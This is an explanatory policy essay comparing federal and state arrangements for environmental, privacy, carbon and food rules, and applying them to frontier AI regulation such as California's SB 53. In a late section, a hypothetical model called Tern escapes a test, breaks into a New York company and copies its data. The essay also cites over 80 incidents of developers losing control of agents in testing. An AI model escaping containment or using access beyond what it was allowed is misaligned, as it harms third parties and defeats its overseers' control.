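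She used measurements from 501 monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995 and combined five common pollutants into an index of water quality. After a state took control of its permits, the index was about 4 percent lower at stations downstream in other states. She estimated the damage at $17 million for 1983, based on what households said they would pay for cleaner rivers.

The study compares different periods at the same station, so permanent differences between places, such as a large city on the river, cannot explain the result. Pollution in the downstream state is also unlikely to have caused the upstream state to take control when it did. But the effect shrank to 2 percent and lost statistical significance when Sigman used yearly averages instead of summer ones. She also found that rivers forming a border were about 6 percent dirtier if at least one of the two states had authority, but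 this result disappeared under a different definition of which stations were close to a border.

Her results also help distinguish exported pollution from a race to the bottom. If states had used their new authority to attract polluters in general, water quality should have declined inside the authorized states too, but Sigman found no significant change there. The harm appeared mainly across the border, where the people affected could not vote against the officials responsible.

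Letting states ignore their neighbors can reduce the benefits of regulation much more than uniform rules do. Millimet describes a simulation by Spencer Banzhaf and Andrew Chupp of air pollution from US power plants. A single national policy produced 0.2 percent less total benefit than the ideal set of state policies, while letting each state consider only its own residents produced 31.5 percent less. In that simulation, the spillovers in Oates's decentralization theorem mattered far more than the differences between states.

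### Three failures with different remedies

Advocates of national rules often treat competition between states, exported harm and weak enforcement as one problem, although each can occur without the others. Revesz criticizes Esty for similarly conflating competition, exported pollution and political processes that undervalue the environment. For example, a state that underestimates a danger because it lacks information would do so even if companies could not move.

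| Failure | Requires companies that can move? | Requires harm across borders? | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for business | Yes | No | National minimum standard |
| Harm exported to other states | No | Yes | National limit on that harm, or liability to the people it affects |
| Weak enforcement | No | No | More money and experts, or a national regulator that can step in |

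A federal minimum standard can keep states from weakening their rules to compete, but it can also encourage them to shift harm to other states. The Clean Air Act's standards for local air quality gave states a reason to let factories build taller chimneys, which carried the pollution to other states. In 1970 only two chimneys in the United States were taller than 500 feet, and by 1985 there were more than 180. A minimum standard for AI would have the same weakness if it covered only harm inside each state.

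National standards are also of little use if states don't enforce them. Eric Helland studied 232 pulp and paper mills in 30 states from 1989 to 1993 and found that inspections were less likely and water pollution was higher where the state, rather than the EPA, was responsible for enforcement. His result does not show whether those states lacked money or lacked the will.

The EPA can take a program back from a state, but Sigman explains that this is expensive and politically difficult. When Arkansas refused to apply national limits to town sewage plants because it found them too strict, the EPA's regional office called taking over the program "an unrealistic option." Congress would face the same difficulty if it let states enforce a national AI law and the national regulator had too few staff to take over from a state.

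### What an AI developer can avoid by moving

Whether Tern's developer can escape a Californian rule by moving depends on what triggers the rule.

| What the developer does | Rule for data centers in California | Rule for companies based in California | Rule for models sold in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its next model in Texas | Escapes | Still bound | Still bound |
| Also moves its headquarters and staff to Texas | Escapes | Escapes | Still bound |
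| Stays in California but stops serving customers there | Still bound if it trains there | Still bound | Escapes |

A developer can escape a state's rule on sales only by no longer selling to customers there. Leaving California would mean losing a lot of revenue, but leaving a small state may cost less than complying with its rule. Rules on sales therefore work best for large states, as in Vogel's theory. Several small states could have a similar effect if they adopted the same rule.

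Developers cannot easily avoid California's SB 53 by moving, because it covers anyone who has trained a frontier model and does not specify a location. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would still have to publish a safety framework. The developer would have a better argument against rules on internal use, since nobody in California would be using the unreleased model or working on it.

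A rule tied only to the place of training is the easiest to avoid, because computing power is easier to move than people. US states already compete hard for data centers, and more than 30 have offered them tax exemptions. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that about 90 percent of the data center investment that received the state's exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere. This is evidence that taxes can affect where companies build data centers, not that safety rules do, but a state that required a license for large training runs would risk losing the same investment.

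Developers have also used the possibility of leaving as an argument against regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, which California's governor later vetoed, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said days later that it had no plans to leave. Such warnings are weak evidence of what a company would do, because it can make them without planning to leave. They can still influence legislators who believe them.

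Companies may also move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. When Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, he blamed a law on what schools must tell parents about their children's gender identity. The next month he supported SB 1047. Counting every departure from California as a response to its AI rules would therefore overstate the effect of those rules.

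The frontier laws don't show a simple race in either direction. California adopted SB 53 although it had the most developers to lose. New York weakened its bill, while Illinois added an audit requirement. New York's change could reflect competition for business, Governor Hochul's stated objection to vague duties, or the convenience of a common text. Three laws are too few to tell these explanations apart. The pollution studies suggest watching enforcement too, since a state that wanted to please a developer could keep its law and investigate less often.

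The harm that a company in one state could cause in others is a stronger reason for national safety rules than competition between states is. California has less than an eighth of the US population, so if a catastrophe affected the whole country evenly, more than 85 percent of the harm would fall on other states. A legislature that weighed only its own residents' safety against the cost to a local company might therefore reject precautions whose benefits to the country exceeded their cost, even if the company could never leave. California has done more than this reasoning would suggest, perhaps because complying with SB 53 costs companies little and because California voters also care about people elsewhere.

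States can instead be too strict with data centers, whose noise and demand for power and water affect the people nearby, while most of the customers live elsewhere. Swire describes how opposition from neighbors can stop a project even when its total benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A state that is too lax about what a developer trains could therefore still be too strict about where the developer puts its computers.

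A national minimum standard would stop developers from choosing among states with different safety rules, but they could still train in another country. Officials in the Australian prime minister's department have recommended trying to attract research and training from frontier companies. Developers could avoid a US rule that applied only to training on US soil by training abroad, while a rule on models sold in the United States would apply wherever the models were trained.

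## Arrangements for sharing authority

A national minimum standard lets every state add stricter rules, which could leave developers with many different sets of rules to follow. A national ceiling gives them a single set but prevents states from strengthening rules that are too weak. Lawmakers in the United States and Canada have tried several arrangements between the two.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who enforces it | Who may depart from it |
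|---|---|---|---|
| One stricter state: US vehicle emissions | The EPA, and California with the EPA's permission | The EPA, California and states that copy California | California; other states can only choose between the two rulebooks |
| National law that yields to an equivalent one: Canadian privacy | Parliament, and provinces with equivalent laws | The regulator for whichever law applies | Provinces whose laws protect people at least as well |
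| National backstop: Canadian carbon pricing | Parliament sets a minimum; provinces can design their own systems | The province, or the federal government if the province falls short | Any province that meets the minimum |
| National rules enforced by states: US food labels | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA and the states | Nobody, unless the FDA grants an exemption |

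### One stricter state

Section 209 of the US Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars and trucks. In 1967 Congress made an exception for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, and California was the only one. California has to ask the EPA for a waiver each time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the EPA must agree unless one of three things is true:

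- California was arbitrary in finding its standards at least as protective overall as the national ones
- the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions"
- they are inconsistent with the act's requirements for national standards, which cover matters such as feasibility and the time manufacturers need

Other states may adopt a California standard that has a waiver, but they must copy it exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. They must also give carmakers at least two years to prepare. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new cars and light trucks registered in 2023.

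For decades the main drawback was delay. The Congressional Research Service counts one refusal among more than 100 requests since 1967. The EPA withdrew one waiver, in 2019, and restored it in 2022. But California applied in January 2022 to enforce new limits on nitrogen oxides from trucks, and the EPA did not approve this until January 2025. If a rule on AI incidents took three years to approve, the models it covered might no longer be in use.

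Five months after the EPA agreed, Congress revoked that waiver and two others. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority repeal a recent federal rule without the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. The EPA had historically treated a waiver as a decision on one state's request, not a rule. *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress* (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that both Congress's auditors and the Senate's adviser on procedure thought the act did not apply. Republicans went ahead, and Trump signed the repeals on June 12, 2025. One repeal took away California's authority to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035.

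California and ten other states sued the same day. Their main argument is that the Congressional Review Act covers general rules and not rulings on a single application, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The court heard the government's motion to dismiss in February 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards (California v. United States, N.D. Cal., 3:25-cv-04966)*. An appeals court ruled in July, but only on whether trade groups could join the case. The main challenge was still pending in November.

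The administration used the method again. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009, and in July it reclassified another two. On September 2 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, issued a preliminary order requiring the agency to withdraw or correct the six reclassifications, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). The administration appealed on September 15, according to Shepardson's *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (2026). In November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure, according to Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver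 ruling* (2026).

The EPA also repealed its own greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. If section 209 still bars states from regulating those gases, as its wording suggests, a state without a waiver cannot replace the repealed standards with its own. The arrangement was based on the assumption that the national government would keep a standard and that California would sometimes go further.

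A similar exception for frontier AI would require Congress to choose the state. In 1967 California had unusual smog and an early start. Today it has most of the leading developers, and so the most to lose if they leave. If Congress admitted every state that already had a frontier law, New York and Illinois would qualify too. Any state it chose would need the continued consent of the national government, which can attack a waiver in ways it cannot attack an ordinary state law.

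### National law that yields to an equivalent one

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), lets the federal cabinet exempt organizations from the Act in a province with a "substantially similar" law. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have such laws, and four other provinces have them for health information only. *Provincial laws that may apply instead of PIPEDA*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, explains that a provincial law must give equal protection, contain PIPEDA's ten principles, provide for independent oversight with the power to investigate, and limit the use of personal information to appropriate purposes.

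A Canadian province may pass a stricter privacy law than the federal one. Quebec, for example, can seek fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, while the federal privacy commissioner cannot impose fines. The federal law still protects people in provinces that have not passed their own.

The exemption covers only what happens within the province. The federal law still applies to personal information that crosses a border, and to banks, telecommunications companies and transportation companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives the example of a British Columbia company that counsels an airline's employees. The company's contract requires it to follow the federal law for those employees' information, while the provincial law covers the rest of its business.

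The border exception matters a great deal for AI because developers collect training data from everywhere. In 2023 the federal commissioner and the regulators of all three provinces began a joint investigation of ChatGPT. On May 6, 2026, they announced that ChatGPT's initial development had not complied with federal or provincial privacy laws (OIPC of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026). OpenAI faced one investigation instead of four, but it took about three years. The investigation had concentrated on early models (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Backgrounder*), and OpenAI had released many newer ones by the time the regulators reported.

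Someone also has to judge whether two laws are equivalent, and review that judgment as the laws change. Canada's federal act sets no date for reexamining a province's exemption. Bill C-36, the privacy bill now before Parliament, would continue to allow exemptions for provinces with equivalent laws, according to Gowling WLG. California's SB 53 does the reverse for incident reporting, allowing the state to accept federal standards as equivalent to its own.

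### A national backstop

Canada's Parliament set a minimum for carbon prices and kept a federal system in reserve. Under a 2018 act, a province could either tax emissions or cap them and let companies trade permits. If the federal cabinet found the province's system too weak, it could apply a federal charge on fuel, a federal price for large industrial emitters, or both.

Canada's federal privacy law applies in a province unless the cabinet exempts that province, whereas the federal carbon price applies only if the cabinet decides that the province needs it.

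At first the federal cabinet was willing to use its power, and in April 2019 it applied the fuel charge in Ontario, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and New Brunswick, whose governments had not set an adequate carbon price. British Columbia and Quebec kept their own systems. The federal government returned most of the revenue to households. The provinces that objected to the charge lost in the Supreme Court in 2021.

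The government then began to make exceptions. In October 2023 it suspended the charge on home heating oil, which is most common in the Atlantic provinces. Saskatchewan, where most homes burn natural gas, responded by refusing to collect the charge on that fuel. In March 2025 Mark Carney, on his first day as prime minister, set the consumer charge to zero from April 1.

British Columbia ended its consumer carbon tax on the same day, although it had introduced the tax in 2008, before there was a national minimum. The province's leaders had come to justify the unpopular tax partly by citing the federal requirement. Quebec kept its permit system. A state's rule can therefore draw political support from a national minimum for years and become vulnerable when that minimum is removed.

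Canada still has a federal minimum carbon price for industrial emitters, but it depends on the federal government's willingness to impose it on a province. Saskatchewan stopped charging its own industrial price in April 2025, and the federal government did not immediately apply the federal one. A federal minimum standard for AI safety would similarly require national officials to declare a state's law inadequate, perhaps when the state's governor belonged to their own party.

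### National rules that states enforce

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 bars states from requiring nutrition labels that differ from the national ones. A state may still sue over misbranded food within its borders, but it must first give the FDA 30 days' notice. If the agency starts enforcement within those 30 days, the state must wait longer, and it cannot sue at all if the agency is diligently pursuing the case in court or has settled it. A state can also adopt the identical rule as state law and enforce that.

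Fu and Phillips-Robins report that state leaders had feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The power to sue addresses the concern about enforcement, and strict national rules addressed the other concern in 1990, but a state can do little if the FDA later lets those rules get out of date. The state can ask the agency for an exemption to meet a particular local need for information, and Congress left warnings about food safety outside the ban. The House draft of the Great American AI Act would divide the work similarly. The German Länder that enforce parts of the EU AI Act must do so, whereas US states could choose whether to sue.

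Congress also delayed much of the labeling act's preemption until the matching federal rules were in place, because manufacturers did not have to use the new nutrition labels until May 1994, three and a half years after the act passed. A federal AI law could likewise keep each state duty in force until a working federal duty replaces it.

### How the division changed for older technologies

Congress rarely decides all at once how the federal and state governments will divide power over a technology. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress displaces state law, it usually sets a federal rule in its place, and that it seldom displaces state law across a whole policy area. Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal rule, because both the companies and the supporters of regulation then have something to gain.

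Aviation came under national control in stages. In 1958 Congress created a single federal agency after several fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that were flying under separate rules. Twenty years later, Congress banned states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Bullock points out that the ban left most state aviation law in place, including laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage and on airport zoning. Control over airport noise took longer to settle because the noise is local but comes from interstate travel. Nobody could have decided who should control it soon after the airplane was invented, when there were no jets or large airports.

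When courts limit state authority before Congress acts, they can leave a gap in regulation, as happened with electricity in the United States. Cities regulated the first power companies, which could send current only a few miles, and states began taking over in 1907. As transmission lines got longer, more power crossed state borders. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price of power sold to a Massachusetts utility. No government could effectively regulate such interstate sales until 1935, when Congress gave a federal agency authority over them and left retail sales to the states.

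In the United States, nuclear regulation began under complete federal control, and the states later gained a larger role. At first, one federal commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Accidents in Idaho and Michigan in the 1960s added to doubts about combining those roles, and Congress later created a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reactor safety has remained federal, but since 1959 the federal regulator has been able to sign agreements giving states control over many radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. Most states have signed one.

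In July 2016, Congress replaced Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food with a weaker national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that three conditions made this possible: Vermont was an outlier, experts saw serious flaws in its rule, and the rule had a real chance of spreading, since about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending. The ban on state labeling requirements took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with the national standard until January 2022, leaving more than five years in which neither state nor national labels were mandatory.

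Bullock concludes from the same history that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law and revisit them often. If Congress enacted whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers, it would displace only the matching parts of laws such as SB 53 and leave state rules on self-driving cars alone. He would accept a ban on state rules with no federal duty in their place only if Congress had decided that nobody should regulate the subject. He suggests that preemption might last two years, after which Congress would have to review the results.

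This history shows what Congress has done, but it doesn't establish what would have worked best. Most of it also comes from a period when Congress could pass laws more easily, and Bullock acknowledges that repeated adjustment may be harder now.

### The case for early, broad preemption

Supporters of broad preemption argue that AI changes too fast for gradual adjustment. Electricity took about four decades to reach half of American homes, while AI models change within months. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024 and calls it a "learning period." He compares it with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access while the industry was young.

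The most familiar argument for federal preemption of state laws is the cost of complying with them. A startup and a large company may need the same legal advice on fifty state laws, but the large company can spread the cost over far more customers. Economists working for California estimated in 2019 that businesses would spend up to $55 billion to start complying with the state's first broad privacy law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors preemption, estimated in 2022 that fifty separate privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

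Both figures are forecasts based on assumed spending per company. They also concern laws that cover many ordinary businesses, whereas the main duties in the frontier AI laws fall on a few large developers. The cost argument is stronger for laws on automated decisions, which can apply to any employer or lender. It is strongest for rules that require companies to make different versions of a product for different states, as some states' gasoline rules did.

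The second argument is that bad rules become permanent. Once companies have hired staff to comply with a state law and auditors have built a business on it, both have reasons to defend it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time to preempt is after conflicting laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. Supporters of early action can reply that this period may be very short for AI. Bullock accepts that the danger of entrenchment strengthens the case for early action.

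Temporary national preemption can become permanent. In the Internet Tax Freedom Act, Congress first banned state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Colorado, by contrast, abandoned its original AI Act before it applied to anyone. State rules are not always so easy to repeal, but a mistake by one state leaves the other 49 free to take a different approach.

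Supporters of federal control also object that a large state can in effect legislate for people who cannot vote there. A developer that retrained a model to satisfy California would probably sell the same version in Texas. Texans are represented in Congress, so a decision made there has a better claim to bind them. This is the most persuasive part of the case when a state rule determines how developers train a model. It is much less persuasive against a duty to send reports to California's government, because reporting doesn't change the product Texans use.

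Congress could wait for a state to go too far and then respond, as it did with Vermont. Supporters of broad preemption doubt that a divided Senate would do so again, so they would rather preempt broadly when they can. But the same division would make it hard to add a federal duty the first law left out, or to return power to the states. Bullock adds that a broad ban on state laws would reduce the pressure on Congress to write federal rules, because the companies that want preemption would already have it.

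A proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is meant to address both concerns. As Bullock describes it, the proposal would create a federal transparency regime slightly stronger than the state ones. In return, Congress would for three years preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosures and mental health. Bullock considers this roughly the right balance, although he thinks the mental health category is too broad and three years may be too long.

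### One incident under each arrangement

Suppose Tern's developer discovers on a Monday morning that the model has escaped a test in San Francisco, broken into a company in New York and copied its data. Nobody is hurt. The national rule requires a report within 15 days, but only if an incident injures someone. California requires a report within 72 hours and also covers break-ins that injure nobody. Texas has no rule. Suppose also that each state's rules apply only to developers headquartered there.

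| Arrangement | Report on this break-in | Reports if it had injured someone | The same injury caused by a Texas developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stricter state | To California within 72 hours, once it has a waiver | One, if California's also counts as the national report | National report within 15 days |
| Yielding to an equivalent law | To California within 72 hours | Two, because the incident crossed a state border | National report within 15 days |
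| National backstop | To California within 72 hours | One, to California | No report until officials apply the national rule in Texas |
| National rule enforced by states | None | One, within 15 days | National report within 15 days |

The last arrangement is the simplest for developers, but no authority learns of the break-in, and California cannot correct the threshold. The table assumes the national threshold is the weaker one. If Congress wrote a broad threshold and a 72-hour deadline, national rules enforced by states would be as fast as any other arrangement and cover more. Congress could also let an agency change the threshold by regulation, so closing a gap would not require another act.

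The waiver works well once California has it. The Clean Air Act treats a car that meets California's standards as meeting the national ones, and an AI law could likewise accept an incident report that meets California's requirements. But if California discovered a new kind of incident and had to wait three years for permission to cover it, Congress could sometimes pass a law sooner.

A federal AI safety law that yields to equivalent state laws would save little work if legislators copied the border exception from Canadian privacy law, because serious AI incidents will often cross borders. They could avoid this by basing the exemption on where the developer is based instead of where the incident occurs. The federal government would then need a right to see every state's reports, or it could miss a pattern involving developers in several states.

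The amount of duplicated work depends more on the paperwork required than on which government has authority. Suppose a first report takes 200 staff hours, each additional version takes 40, and an hour costs $150. One report would cost $30,000, versions for three states $42,000, and versions for fifty states $324,000. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Reporting 80 such incidents would cost $2.4 million with one report each, about $3.4 million with versions for three states, and $25.9 million with versions for fifty.

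A large developer could afford even the highest of these costs, but time would be a more serious problem. Fifty versions of the report would take 2,160 hours, equivalent to 30 people working nonstop for 72 hours, when the same engineers should be containing the incident. With a common form and one website that sent the report to every authority entitled to it, the developer would have to write it only once. States could then keep different deadlines, and a state that wanted more information could ask for it after the emergency.

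Governments that shared reports would still have to decide who investigates. If fifty attorneys general each demanded documents about the same break-in, most of the savings would disappear. The food labeling act offers one solution, since a state must give the national agency 30 days' notice before it sues and can act if the agency does nothing. Thirty days may be too long to wait for a court order to stop an unsafe AI test, so a law that copied this procedure would need an exception for emergencies.
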